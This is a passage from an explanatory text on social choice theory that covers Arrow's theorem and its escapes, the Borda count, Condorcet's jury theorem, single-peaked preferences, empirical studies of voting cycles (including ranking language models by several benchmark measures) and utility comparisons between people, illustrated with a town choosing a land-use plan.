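We can replace the first option in the same way. If the members of G rank the options z, x, y and everyone else puts x last, the town ranks z above x and x above y, so G is decisive for z over y. By replacing one option at a time, we can get from any pair to any other. We can even reverse a pair, going from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, then to y over x. So G is decisive over every pair.

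Next we split a decisive group. Take any decisive group with at least two members, divide it into two parts, G1 and G2, and suppose people have these rankings:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | x | y | z |
| G2 | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

Everyone in G1 and G2 prefers y to z, and the two groups together are decisive, so the town ranks y above z. How does the town rank x and y?

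- If it ranks y above x, then G2 has won against everyone else, because only G2 prefers y to x. So G2 is decisive.
- Otherwise it ranks x at least as high as y. Since y is above z, x is above z as well. Only G1 prefers x to z, so G1 has won against everyone else and is decisive.

Either way, part of the group is decisive on its own. We can keep splitting the decisive part until one person is left. If we always split as evenly as possible, a town of 1,000 voters takes at most ten rounds. The last person is decisive alone, which makes them a dictator.

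If G1, G2 and everyone else were groups of equal size, majority voting on the rankings in the table would produce a cycle, as it does with the rankings of Wes, Rosa and Carl. A rule that must always produce a transitive ranking has to break the cycle somewhere, and wherever it does, a smaller group overrules the rest.

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule breaks one of the conditions for some possible rankings, but the rankings people actually have may not be among them. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent.

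### Leaving some pairs unranked

The proof needs a complete ranking only when it compares x and y after the split. If the town doesn't rank y above x, completeness implies that it ranks x at least as high as y. If the town could leave the two unranked, it wouldn't have to do either, and neither part of the group would have to be decisive. Dominance already leaves many pairs unranked, so giving up completeness might seem a minor concession.

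Weymark (1984) showed in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that if we drop completeness but keep unrestricted domain, transitivity, the Pareto principle and independence, there must still be an oligarchy, which is a dictator if it has only one member. If all members of the oligarchy prefer one option to another, the town ranks the first one higher. If any two members have opposite preferences about a pair of options, the town leaves that pair unranked.

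We can see where the oligarchy comes from by taking two decisive groups, G and H, and giving people these rankings:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both G and H | x | y | z |
| Only in G | z | x | y |
| Only in H | y | z | x |
| In neither | z | y | x |

Everyone in G prefers x to y, and everyone in H prefers y to z, so the town ranks x above y and y above z, and by transitivity x above z. Only the people in both groups prefer x to z. Everyone else prefers z to x, so the people in both groups are decisive on their own. There must be some such people, because otherwise everyone would prefer z to x and the town would have to rank z above x. Overlaps of decisive groups are therefore decisive, and the overlap of all of them is the smallest decisive group. This argument does not use completeness.

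Each member of that smallest group has a veto. Suppose one member prefers y to x, but the town ranks x above y. Then the people who prefer x to y have won against everyone else, so they are a decisive group. But the member with the veto isn't one of them, although the smallest group lies inside every decisive group. (If some people are indifferent between x and y, the argument needs one more step.)

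The town can't call such a pair equally good either, for the same reason that Leo's two careers weren't equally good. Suppose one oligarch, Olga, prefers x to y, another, Pete, prefers y to x, and the town calls x and y equally good. If everyone ranks a new option z just above x, the town must rank z above x, and therefore above y. But Pete still prefers y to z and can veto that ranking. So the town has to leave x and y unranked against each other.

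The conditions allow the oligarchy to be any set of people, such as the landowners or the council's three oldest members. But if the rule treats everyone alike, the oligarchy must be the whole town, so everyone has a veto. If we also strengthen the Pareto principle so that the town prefers x to y whenever someone does and nobody prefers y to x, Weymark proves that only one rule remains. This rule is the strong Pareto rule, under which x R y exactly when x R_i y for every person i.

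The strong Pareto rule is dominance applied across people. Ana, Ben and Cleo agreed only that B and C beat the golf course, so the rule leaves the other eight pairs unranked. It ranks even fewer pairs in larger groups. If each of ten people were equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, they would all agree on only one pair in 512 on average. A town that gives up completeness, keeps the other conditions and also treats everyone alike can therefore do little more than identify the dominated options.

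### Calling disagreements ties

Another approach keeps the group's comparisons complete and weakens transitivity. If the group prefers x to y and y to z, it must still prefer x to z, but if x ties with y and y ties with z, x no longer has to tie with z. Sen showed in 1969 that some rules without a dictator then meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Sen's example, the Pareto extension rule, treats two options as tied whenever some people prefer one and others prefer the other.

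Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare this with the strong Pareto rule. In their example, one person ranks the options x, y, z; another ranks them y, x, z; and a third ranks them x, z, y.

| Pair | Who prefers what | Strong Pareto rule | Pareto extension rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | Two prefer x, one prefers y | Unranked | Tied |
| y and z | Two prefer y, one prefers z | Unranked | Tied |
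| x and z | All prefer x | x is better | x is better |

The Pareto extension rule ties x with y and y with z but still ranks x above z. Its ties can't mean that the options are equally good, because then x and z would be equally good too. Like the Pareto rule, it rejects z and leaves x and y. But it counts x and y as at least as good as every other option, so both qualify as best. They qualify only because the rule treats options that the Pareto rule can't compare as tied.

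The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that all other rules of this kind have an oligarchy. Its members get their way when they are unanimous, and the whole group is indifferent when they disagree. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, calls this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block a decision. He thought it a terrible way to govern a large group, because a small oligarchy is undemocratic and a large one is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

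Duddy and Piggins find giving up completeness more attractive than giving up transitivity, and they cite the mathematician Robert Aumann, who called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. But they dislike how abruptly both rules react to a single dissenter. If 999 people prefer x to y and one disagrees, the strong Pareto rule treats the pair just as it would if the group were evenly split.

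Their alternative, the proportional rule, sets the degree to which "the group prefers x to y" is true equal to the share of people who prefer x to y. One dissenter in a thousand lowers this figure from 1 to 0.999, but nobody can lower it to 0 alone, so everyone's veto is weak. Whether this avoids the strong veto depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees. One version requires the figure for x over z to be at least the sum of the figures for x over y and y over z, minus 1. The rule satisfies this version because anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A stricter version requires the figure for x over z to be at least the smaller of the other two. The rule does not satisfy that version, and Duddy and Piggins show that requiring it brings back the strong veto.

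For Wes, Rosa and Carl, the proportional rule gives 2/3 for Y over X, 2/3 for X over Z and 2/3 for Z over Y. This accurately describes their disagreement but doesn't help them choose a plan.

### Letting other options count

In the 2014 article *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard traces the impossibility mainly to the combination of independence and the idea that one fixed group ranking should settle every choice, whichever options are available. Many voting rules give up independence. The best known is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, though Ramon Lull had proposed it in the thirteenth. With four options, each voter's favourite gets 4 points, the next gets 3, then 2, then 1, and the option with the most points wins.

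A worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia fits the town if we leave out the golf course and the voters are Ana, who ranks the other plans A, B, C, D, and two residents with Ben's weights, who rank them B, A, C, D.

| Ana's ranking | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 | B |
| A, C, D, B | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | A |

B wins 11 points to 10. But if Ana moves B from second place to last, B loses two points and A wins. Ana prefers A to B in both cases, and the other two prefer B to A in both, so independence requires the town to rank A and B the same way each time.

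If Ana really prefers B to C and D, she has won by misreporting her ranking. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that the method was meant for honest people. Lull and the fifteenth-century philosopher Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the method for electing Holy Roman Emperors, wanted voters to swear to tell the truth.

Even when everyone votes honestly, the winner can depend on which other options are on the ballot. Suppose Ana's real ranking is A, C, D, B. All three voters then prefer A to both C and D. If only A and B were on the ballot, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B would win by 5 to 4. Adding C and D makes A win by 10 to 9. The proposed car park had the same effect on the council's rescaled scores.

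The Borda count can also reject an option that a majority prefers to every other option. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* describes a simplified US presidential election in which 100,000 voters rank four candidates, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Gore would beat each rival in a two-way vote, including Bush by 51,000 to 49,000. But Bush wins the Borda count with 246,000 points to Gore's 200,000, because 48,000 of Bush's supporters rank the minor candidate Pat Buchanan second and Gore third. If they had swapped those two, Gore would have won with 248,000 points, even though no voter's preference between Gore and Bush would have changed.

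There are better reasons for using information about other options. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives an example in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. One test of fairness is whether either of them would rather have the other's basket. Suppose we are deciding whether to move an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann. She wants the change and he doesn't, so their preferences about it aren't enough to decide. To apply the fairness test, we need their preferences about swapping baskets. But the swap is a different option, so independence rules out using those preferences.

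In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2022) try to weaken independence while keeping what is right about it. They compare two elections with three voters.

| Voter | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| i | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| j | b, a, c | b, c, a |
| k | a, b, c | c, a, b |

In both elections, i and k prefer a to b, and j prefers b to a. In the first, we can reasonably conclude that the group prefers a to b. In the second, the rankings form a symmetrical cycle, so a rule that treats all voters and all candidates alike, and produces no cycles, can't rank any candidate above another. Yet independence requires the same group ranking of a and b in both elections. Holliday and Kelley conclude that two votes to one can be enough to rank a above b in one context but not in another.

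In their model, the advantage of x over y depends only on how people rank x and y, such as the number of people who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. The standard is how large that advantage must be for the group to rank x above y, and it may depend on how people rank the other options. The standard is never below zero, and if x has an advantage of 1 over y, then y has an advantage of −1 over x. Changes in how people rank other options can therefore stop the group from ranking x above y, but can't make it rank y above x. Under the Borda count, such changes can reverse the group's ranking, as happened when Ana moved B.

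One rule that fits the model ranks x above y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x in a majority vote also beats y. In the first election, nothing beats a, and only a beats b, so the group's ranking is a, b, c. In the second, a beats b, but c beats a without beating b, so the rule leaves a and b unranked. The other pairs are unranked for the same reason. The rule can also rank some options that are part of a cycle. Suppose a beats b and c, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a and b. Only d beats a, and d also beats b, so the group ranks a above b.

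This covering rule treats all people equally and all options equally, respects unanimous preferences, is transitive and gives nobody a veto. When majority preferences contain no cycle, it follows the majority. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it puts the five plans in the order B, A, C, D, E. This ranks all ten pairs of plans, whereas the strong Pareto rule ranks two.

But the covering rule still doesn't always produce a complete ranking. Arrow insisted on completeness because some outcome will follow whatever a group does, so the group can't abstain from choosing. Holliday and Kelley reply that the group can choose any option that is maximal in Sen's sense. X, Y and Z are all maximal, so the group can choose any of them.

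Every other rule in the model that produces a complete ranking has a similar problem. The economist Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that if there are at least four options and a rule produces complete, transitive rankings, respects unanimity and never reverses the order of two options because of other options, then there is someone the group can never overrule, meaning that whenever this person prefers x to y, the group ranks x at least as high as y. A town that wants a complete ranking and no such person must accept reversals like those of the Borda count or use more information than rankings contain.

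### One person with several criteria

Arrow's proof also applies when one person ranks options by several criteria. A "dictator" is then a single criterion that settles every comparison on which it isn't neutral. If Wes alone chose between X, Y and Z by preferring whichever plan was better on more of the three values, his preferences would form the same cycle. The mathematician Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that this was why experiments had often found cycles in individual people's preferences. The philosopher Samir Okasha has applied the theorem to scientists who compare theories by simplicity, scope and fit with the data, and argues that it threatens the rationality of choosing between theories.

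The philosopher Susan Hurley objects that a criterion's ranking of the options is fixed, while a person's can change. Residents might rank the closed reserve and the sports fields either way, but the reserve is better for wildlife. If each criterion can rank the options in only one way, it makes no sense to demand a rule that works for every possible ranking.

This objection removes the assumption of an unrestricted domain, but related theorems do not need it. They apply to a single set of rankings and replace independence with a condition called neutrality. Under neutrality, if every criterion ranks option A against B the same way it ranks C against D, the overall ranking must do so too.

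A neutral rule can never pick either compromise among the town's original plans, the reserve with footpaths (B) or the wooded park (C), as the single best. B is better than D for wildlife and worse for recreation, and A compares with B in the same way. So a neutral rule that ranks B above D must also rank A above B, and one that ties B with D must also tie A with B. If the rule ranks D above B, then B is not first in that case either. The same reasoning applies to C.

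A council that weights wildlife and recreation equally doesn't have this difficulty. It prefers B to both D and A, because gaining 6 points for wildlife makes up for losing 4 for recreation, but gaining 2 does not. The two comparisons have the same pattern and differ only in the size of the wildlife gain, which rankings leave out.

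## When can a vote identify a single best option?

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based on rankings works for every possible set of rankings, but many votes are easier. The easiest are on questions with a correct answer. Suppose the council wants to know whether bitterns, shy wading birds, would nest in the closed reserve, and asks 101 residents to study the evidence and vote yes or no. If each resident has a 60% chance of being right and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

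Condorcet proved the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. It needs two assumptions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above 1/2 whichever answer is correct.
- Independence: once we fix the correct answer, knowing how one person voted tells us nothing about how anyone else did.

Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, we expect about 61 correct votes. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are correct, which is about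 two standard deviations below that.

If each resident were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also explains that if everyone copies a few opinion leaders, votes aren't independent and the majority is no more reliable than a small group. Even people who think for themselves may all rely on the same bird survey, and if it is misleading, adding more voters won't help.

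Ana, Ben and Cleo already accept every score in the town's table, so when they vote between the reserve with footpaths and the sports fields, they aren't estimating anything about the site. The jury theorem applies to their vote only if one weighting of the scores is correct. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* likewise explicitly assumes, in its version of the argument, that one of the two options is objectively better and that each vote is an imperfect observation of which one.

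Even if a correct weighting exists, the council would need a reason to think residents are right about it more than half the time. It can compare their past predictions about birds with what the birds did, but it has nothing comparable to check their weightings against. Residents who grew up in the same town may also share moral blind spots. If no weighting is correct, a vote of 60 to 41 shows only how many people want each plan.

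That can still be a good reason to adopt the more popular plan. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind in the right direction, so that one person switching sides breaks a tie. This argument doesn't assume that there is a correct answer. But with three or more options, head-to-head votes can produce a cycle, as they did for Wes, Rosa and Carl. A vote then identifies a single option only if there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats or ties every other in head-to-head majority votes.

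### Options on a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a condition that guarantees a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The condition is that rankings are single-peaked, which means we can arrange the options in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose five residents with single-peaked rankings want the town to spend 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 million euros on the site. The residents who want 4, 7 and 9 all prefer the median, 4, to any smaller budget, and those who want 1, 2 and 4 all prefer it to any larger one, so 4 always wins a majority. The same argument works for any odd number of people, so the median person's favourite is always a Condorcet winner when rankings are single-peaked.

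The median also gives people no reason to exaggerate. If the resident who wants 9 million asks for 20 million, the median stays at 4, whereas the average would rise from 4.6 to 6.8.

We can arrange the town's four undominated plans in a line from most wildlife to most recreation: A, B, C, D.

| Resident | Weight on wildlife | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | A, B, C, D |
| Ben | 0.55 | B, A, C, D |
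| Cleo | 0.2 | D, C, B, A |

All three rankings are single-peaked on this line. The favourites are A, B and D, so the median favourite is B, the reserve with footpaths. Ben and Cleo prefer it to A, Ana and Ben prefer it to C and D, and all three prefer it to the golf course. B is therefore the Condorcet winner.

### People who differ in one weight

Weighted sums don't always give single-peaked rankings. Suppose Finn, whose weight on wildlife is 0.3, takes Ben's place. He ranks the plans D, B, C, A. Each person's last choice must be at one end of the line, and A and D are both last choices, so they have to be the ends. Cleo's ranking then requires C to be next to D, while Finn's requires B to be next to D, so no line fits both rankings.

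There is still a Condorcet winner, because we can put the people in order instead of the plans. Let x and y be any two options, with wildlife scores x₁ and y₁ and recreation scores x₂ and y₂. For someone with weight w on wildlife, the lead of x over y is

w(x₁ − y₁) + (1 − w)(x₂ − y₂).

One option's lead over another changes at a steady rate as w rises, so it can change sign at most once. B's lead over A, for example, changes sign at w = 2/3.

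Suppose an odd number of people are ordered by their weights, and the middle person prefers x to y. Everyone on at least one side of the middle person must agree. If someone with a lower weight and someone with a higher weight both disagreed, x's lead over y would have to change sign twice, which it can't. The middle person and the side that agrees form a majority, so, leaving ties aside, the majority ranks every pair of options as the middle person does. The majority's ranking has no cycles because the middle person's has none.

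Ben is the middle person between Ana and Cleo, so the majority ranks the plans as he does (B, A, C, D, E). If Finn replaced Ben, the majority would agree with Finn and choose D. The proof also works for more than two values if people differ in only one weight. For example, they might agree on how to balance recreation against cost and disagree only about how much wildlife matters.

B wins the majority vote, but it isn't best by everyone's standard, since Ana ranks it second and Cleo ranks it third. The vote also doesn't show that Ben's weight is correct. He decides the result only because one person's weight is lower than his and the other's is higher. A winning plan doesn't have to be a compromise. If 51 residents had Cleo's weight and 50 had Ana's, the middle resident would have Cleo's weight, and the town would build sports fields, which 50 residents rank last among the five plans.

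### Three or more values

When people differ in more than one weight, there may be no middle person. Wes, Rosa and Carl each care about only one value, and each about a different one, so two of the three give any one value a weight of 0. The median weight for every value is therefore 0, and a councillor with those weights would care about none of the values.

A majority winner can easily fail to exist when people disagree along more than one dimension, such as how much to spend on each of several projects. In the simplest model, each person has an ideal point in the space of options and likes options less the further they are from it. The political economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a majority winner then requires a kind of symmetry. If there is an odd number of people and no two share an ideal point, the winner must be one person's ideal point, with everyone else's paired off on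 exactly opposite sides of it. If one of the paired points moves slightly out of line with the other two, there is no winner. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, call this condition highly unlikely in large national elections.

Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without this symmetry, a majority cycle can extend through the whole set of options. Whoever controls the order of the votes may then be able to lead the group from any option to any other. As a simpler example, suppose the council has a grant of 90,000 euros to divide between wildlife, recreation and the town's savings, and must return whatever it doesn't allocate. Wes, Rosa and Carl each want as much as possible for one of the three, with Carl now favouring savings. The chair starts with an equal split and puts one new proposal at a time against the last winner.

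| Proposal | Wildlife | Recreation | Savings | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | |
| 1 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 | Wes and Rosa |
| 2 | 0 | 46,000 | 44,000 | Rosa and Carl |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 45,000 | Wes and Carl |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Wes and Rosa |

After four majority votes, the council returns 87,000 euros, and all three councillors are worse off than with the equal split. The chair can bring this about only if the councillors treat each vote as the last one and can't bring back the equal split. If they foresaw this result, they could refuse the first proposal.

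Some groups avoid cycles even with many values. Sen proved in 1966 that majority preferences are transitive under value restriction, a weaker condition than single-peakedness. It requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks last, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. As with Black's result, the simplest version assumes an odd number of people and no ties. Single-peaked rankings meet the condition because nobody ranks the option between the other two last. Wes, Rosa and Carl's rankings don't meet it because each of their three plans comes first for one of them, second for another and last for the third.

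Cleo, Finn and Ana meet the condition although no line suits them all. For example, none of them thinks C is the best of B, C and D. Rankings that differ in only one weight always meet the condition, and the graph of the front shows why. For any three undominated plans, if the middle one lies above the straight line between the outer two, as B does between A and D, its total is higher than some average of theirs, so it is never the worst. If it lies below the line, as C does between B and D, its total is lower than some average of theirs, so it is never the best.

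### How often majorities cycle

Large groups rarely meet such conditions exactly, because almost every possible ranking has at least a few supporters. Whether a cycle occurs depends on how common each ranking is. In the usual theoretical benchmark, every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Under this assumption, when there are very many voters, the chance that one option beats all the others is 91.2% with three options, 74.9% with five and 51.1% with ten (Harrison-Trainor, 2020, *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*).

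Even the first figure is higher than the 75% we would get if all outcomes of the three head-to-head votes were equally likely. There are eight possible outcomes, and all but two, which are cycles, produce a winner. A winner is more likely than 75% because each voter's own ranking is consistent, so an option that beats one rival is more likely to beat another too.

Real voters produce far fewer cycles than this model predicts. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, used 1,022 German surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which people rated politicians from −5 to 5. Among 181,579 groups of three politicians, Song found 206 cycles, some involving ties. That is about one in 881, compared with about one in 11 under the random model. Many of the groups overlap, so they aren't all separate tests, but overlap can't explain a gap this large.

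Barbaro and Kurella looked at 253 national elections in 59 countries. They turned the ratings that 424,413 survey respondents gave to parties or candidates into rankings, then compared every pair. All 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential elections had a majority winner. The exception was Peru's 2011 presidential election, which had a cycle instead, but the cycle disappeared when they adjusted for groups that were under-represented in the survey.

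In actual elections, too, one candidate usually beats every other head to head. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found such a candidate in all but two of 538 US elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones. One of the US exceptions was the 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), earlier checks of hundreds of elections had found only one other documented exception, a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis.

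Cycles are rare in these elections partly because voters judge parties largely by how far they are from their own position on the left-right scale. Few voters therefore rank a centre party last, so their rankings roughly satisfy Sen's condition. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 would have beaten every other party head to head, although only 12% of voters chose it. Fewer than 20% of respondents ranked it below both the conservative VVD and the left-wing GroenLinks.

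Most of these electorates were still divided on more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella needed two dimensions to describe people's ratings in 34% of elections and three in another 49%. This is consistent with Plott's and McKelvey's results, which concern options that can lie anywhere in the space. An election offers a handful of parties, while a council that writes its own proposals can add more between votes, as the chair did with the grant.

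Other kinds of choice produce a winner less often. In 22,309 internet polls, Todd and Volić found an option that beat every other only 73.6% of the time. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of rankings, including sports results. Overall, 86% had such an option, but only 37% of city rankings did. In another 28% of city rankings, some option lost no comparison but tied at least one. In the remaining 35%, every option lost at least one comparison. The record of national elections is therefore weak evidence about disputes in which people compare many options by many unrelated standards.

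### Whether discussion brings rankings into line

Discussion might make cycles less likely without bringing people to the same conclusion. Residents could agree that the choice is a trade-off between wildlife and recreation, and on where each plan lies between the two, but still want different plans. Political theorists call this shared understanding meta-agreement.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues, such as electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. In each poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, spends a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. For each issue, the researchers looked for the ordering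 of the options on which the largest share of people had single-peaked rankings, and recorded that share.

The share rose by 10 percentage points on average, and the rise depended on how familiar the issue was.

| Issues | Average change in the share |
|---|---|
| Seven with little public attention beforehand | +14 points |
| Three with moderate attention | +12 points |
| Three with a lot of attention | −1 point |

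The proportion rose most, from 52% to 80%, on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. It fell from 83% to 78% on whether Australia should become a republic.

The political scientist Ian Shapiro had argued that any such effect would come from people simply agreeing more. But agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. Another critic, Jonathan Aldred, suggested that participants might just adopt ready-made rankings from politicians. List and colleagues reply that the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew most about the issue at the end and by only 5 points among the rest. This suggests that learning plays a part, though people who learn a lot may also differ in other ways.

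In New Haven, the researchers also had half of the participants discuss tax sharing first and the other half discuss the local airport first. In each half, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came around the time that group discussed it, so reading the news or the briefing material beforehand can't explain much of the rise.

All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, though discussion changed the winner on eight of them. The study supports the claim that discussion gives rankings more structure, but it doesn't show that discussion can remove a cycle at the top, because no issue had one to begin with.

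Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, use computer simulations to argue that the usual account of how discussion prevents cycles needs qualifying. Other critics think meta-agreement is too much to expect of people with different values. If Ana and Cleo persuade the town that the site is a choice between wildlife and recreation, they remove the risk of a cycle partly by leaving out Carl's view that the choice is about money. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether cost should count, which is one of the things they disagree about.

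### Ranking AI models by several measures

The same conditions can be tested when the "voters" are standards rather than people. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tests them on language models that had taken MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each performance measure ranks the models and counts as one vote. Four of the six measures in the main analysis were versions of accuracy, and the other two were speed and output length.

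On questions about formal logic, three of the models formed a cycle:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three measures. Gordienko and colleagues searched a slightly different list of measures and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

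To measure how common cycles were overall, the analysis tested every combination of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures on every subject, for a total of 198,702 cases. The majority ranking was transitive in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. Rankings were single-peaked in 69% of cases, compared with 35% for random rankings.

These averages depend heavily on which measures get a vote.

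| Three measures | Single-peaked | Transitive majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.8% | 80.8% |

The accuracy measures differ mainly in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, so they rank the models in nearly the same way. When a vote includes two of them and one measure of efficiency, accuracy usually decides the result. The result is then consistent because accuracy has two of the three votes, which is an unstated choice of weights.

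On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for comparing simpler machine-learning methods, the three measures were accuracy, training time and running time. None of the datasets gave single-peaked rankings, yet 40 gave a transitive majority ranking, and on 61 one method beat every other in a majority vote. Black's condition, that rankings be single-peaked, is sufficient for a winner, but these results show that it is far from necessary.

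When there is no winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the smallest group of options that each beat everything outside the group. This shortlist was smaller than the full set on 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets without a winner. They suggest choosing from the shortlist by whatever matters most for the purpose, such as accuracy. The council could do the same with a cycle among its plans, but it would first have to agree on which value matters most.

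## Does measuring how strongly people care settle the weights?

The town built sports fields because 51 residents with Cleo's weight outvoted 50 with Ana's, regardless of how much each side stood to gain or lose. A council could take strength of preference into account if it could measure it, and economists have a way to do this for one person. But to combine two people's measurements, the council has to decide how much a unit on one person's scale is worth on the other's, which again means choosing weights.

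### A utility scale from lotteries

Suppose the town owns an empty building that could become a gym, a café or a library. Paula prefers them in that order and Quinn in the reverse order. To find out how strongly Paula feels about the café, we can offer her a choice between the café for certain and a lottery between the gym and the library. She takes the lottery if the gym is nearly certain and the café if the gym is very unlikely. Suppose she is indifferent when the gym has a 40% chance. If we rate the gym at 10 and the library at 0, the café gets 4, the lottery's average rating. Quinn is indifferent when the lottery gives the library, his favourite, an 80% chance and the gym 20%.

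| Option | Paula | Quinn |
|---|---|---|
| Gym | 10 | 0 |
| Café | 4 | 8 |
| Library | 0 | 10 |

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists whenever a person's preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, must not change which lottery the person prefers. And no option can be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The person then always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, as described in expected utility theory.

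The scale can also be used to compare the sizes of one person's gains, as Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Paula gains 6 when the gym replaces the café and 4 when the café replaces the library. This means she would choose a coin toss between the gym and the library, which averages 5, over the café for certain.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If we had rated Paula's library at 50 and her gym at 150, the café would get 90, and the scale would predict the same choices. In general, if u fits a person's choices, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b.

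That is harmless for one person, but it matters when we add two people's ratings. Adding the two columns gives 10 for the gym, 12 for the café and 10 for the library, so the café wins. If we multiply Quinn's ratings by 10, the totals are 10, 84 and 100, and the library wins. If we multiply Paula's by 10 instead, they are 100, 48 and 10, and the gym wins. Neither change affects any choice that Paula or Quinn would make alone. The café wins only if a unit on Paula's original scale counts for between 1/2 and 4/3 of a unit on Quinn's.

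### Why separate scales don't escape Arrow's theorem

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even if the group knows everyone's utilities, as long as it can't compare them between people. To see why, suppose the town has to rank the gym against the café. Independence means that only people's utilities for those two options can affect the result. Paula rates the gym 10 and the café 4. By changing her zero and unit, we can turn these numbers into 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999, or any other pair in which the first is higher. So the town can learn from her numbers only that she prefers the gym. The same is true of everyone else, so the town has only rankings to use, and Arrow's proof applies.

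Paula's 4 is informative only because it places the café 40% of the way from the library to the gym, and independence stops the town from using that fact. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) argues that this restriction is unreasonable, using an example by the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer the first of two policies because it gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. Only the second policy would cure the fifth child's fatal illness. We could show how little the extra toy matters to the four by asking how they would rate outcomes in which they themselves die, but independence doesn't let us use those ratings because those outcomes aren't among the options.

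### Comparing gains and comparing levels

The impossibility disappears if we can compare people's gains or their levels of well-being. Harsanyi imagines having a spare concert ticket to give to a friend. Asking which friend would enjoy the concert most compares gains, which utilitarians need to do because they add up people's gains and losses. Applying the max-min rule requires comparing levels instead, to find out which friend is worst off.

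| Change to the ratings | Gym | Café | Library | Highest total | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0 | 4, 8 | 0, 10 | Café | Café |
| Add 10 to all of Paula's | 20, 0 | 14, 8 | 10, 10 | Café | Library |
| Square everyone's | 100, 0 | 16, 64 | 0, 100 | Gym and library tie | Café |

Adding 10 to Paula's ratings leaves every gain the same size, so the same option still has the highest total, but it changes who is worst off. Squaring all the ratings preserves who is better off than whom, so the max-min rule still picks the café. But it changes the sizes of the gains, and the café now has the lowest total.

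Some rules need even less information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that requires only information about who falls below a common threshold, such as a poverty line. Under this rule, the better option is the one that leaves fewer people below the line.

Someone who accepts lottery-based scales can't compare people's levels of well-being without also comparing their gains. Suppose Paula with her gym is as well off as Quinn with his library, and Paula with a library is as well off as Quinn with a gym. Then both gain equally from getting their favourite instead of their least favourite, which fixes the exchange rate between their units. Harsanyi notes that someone who accepts only rankings can compare levels without comparing gains.

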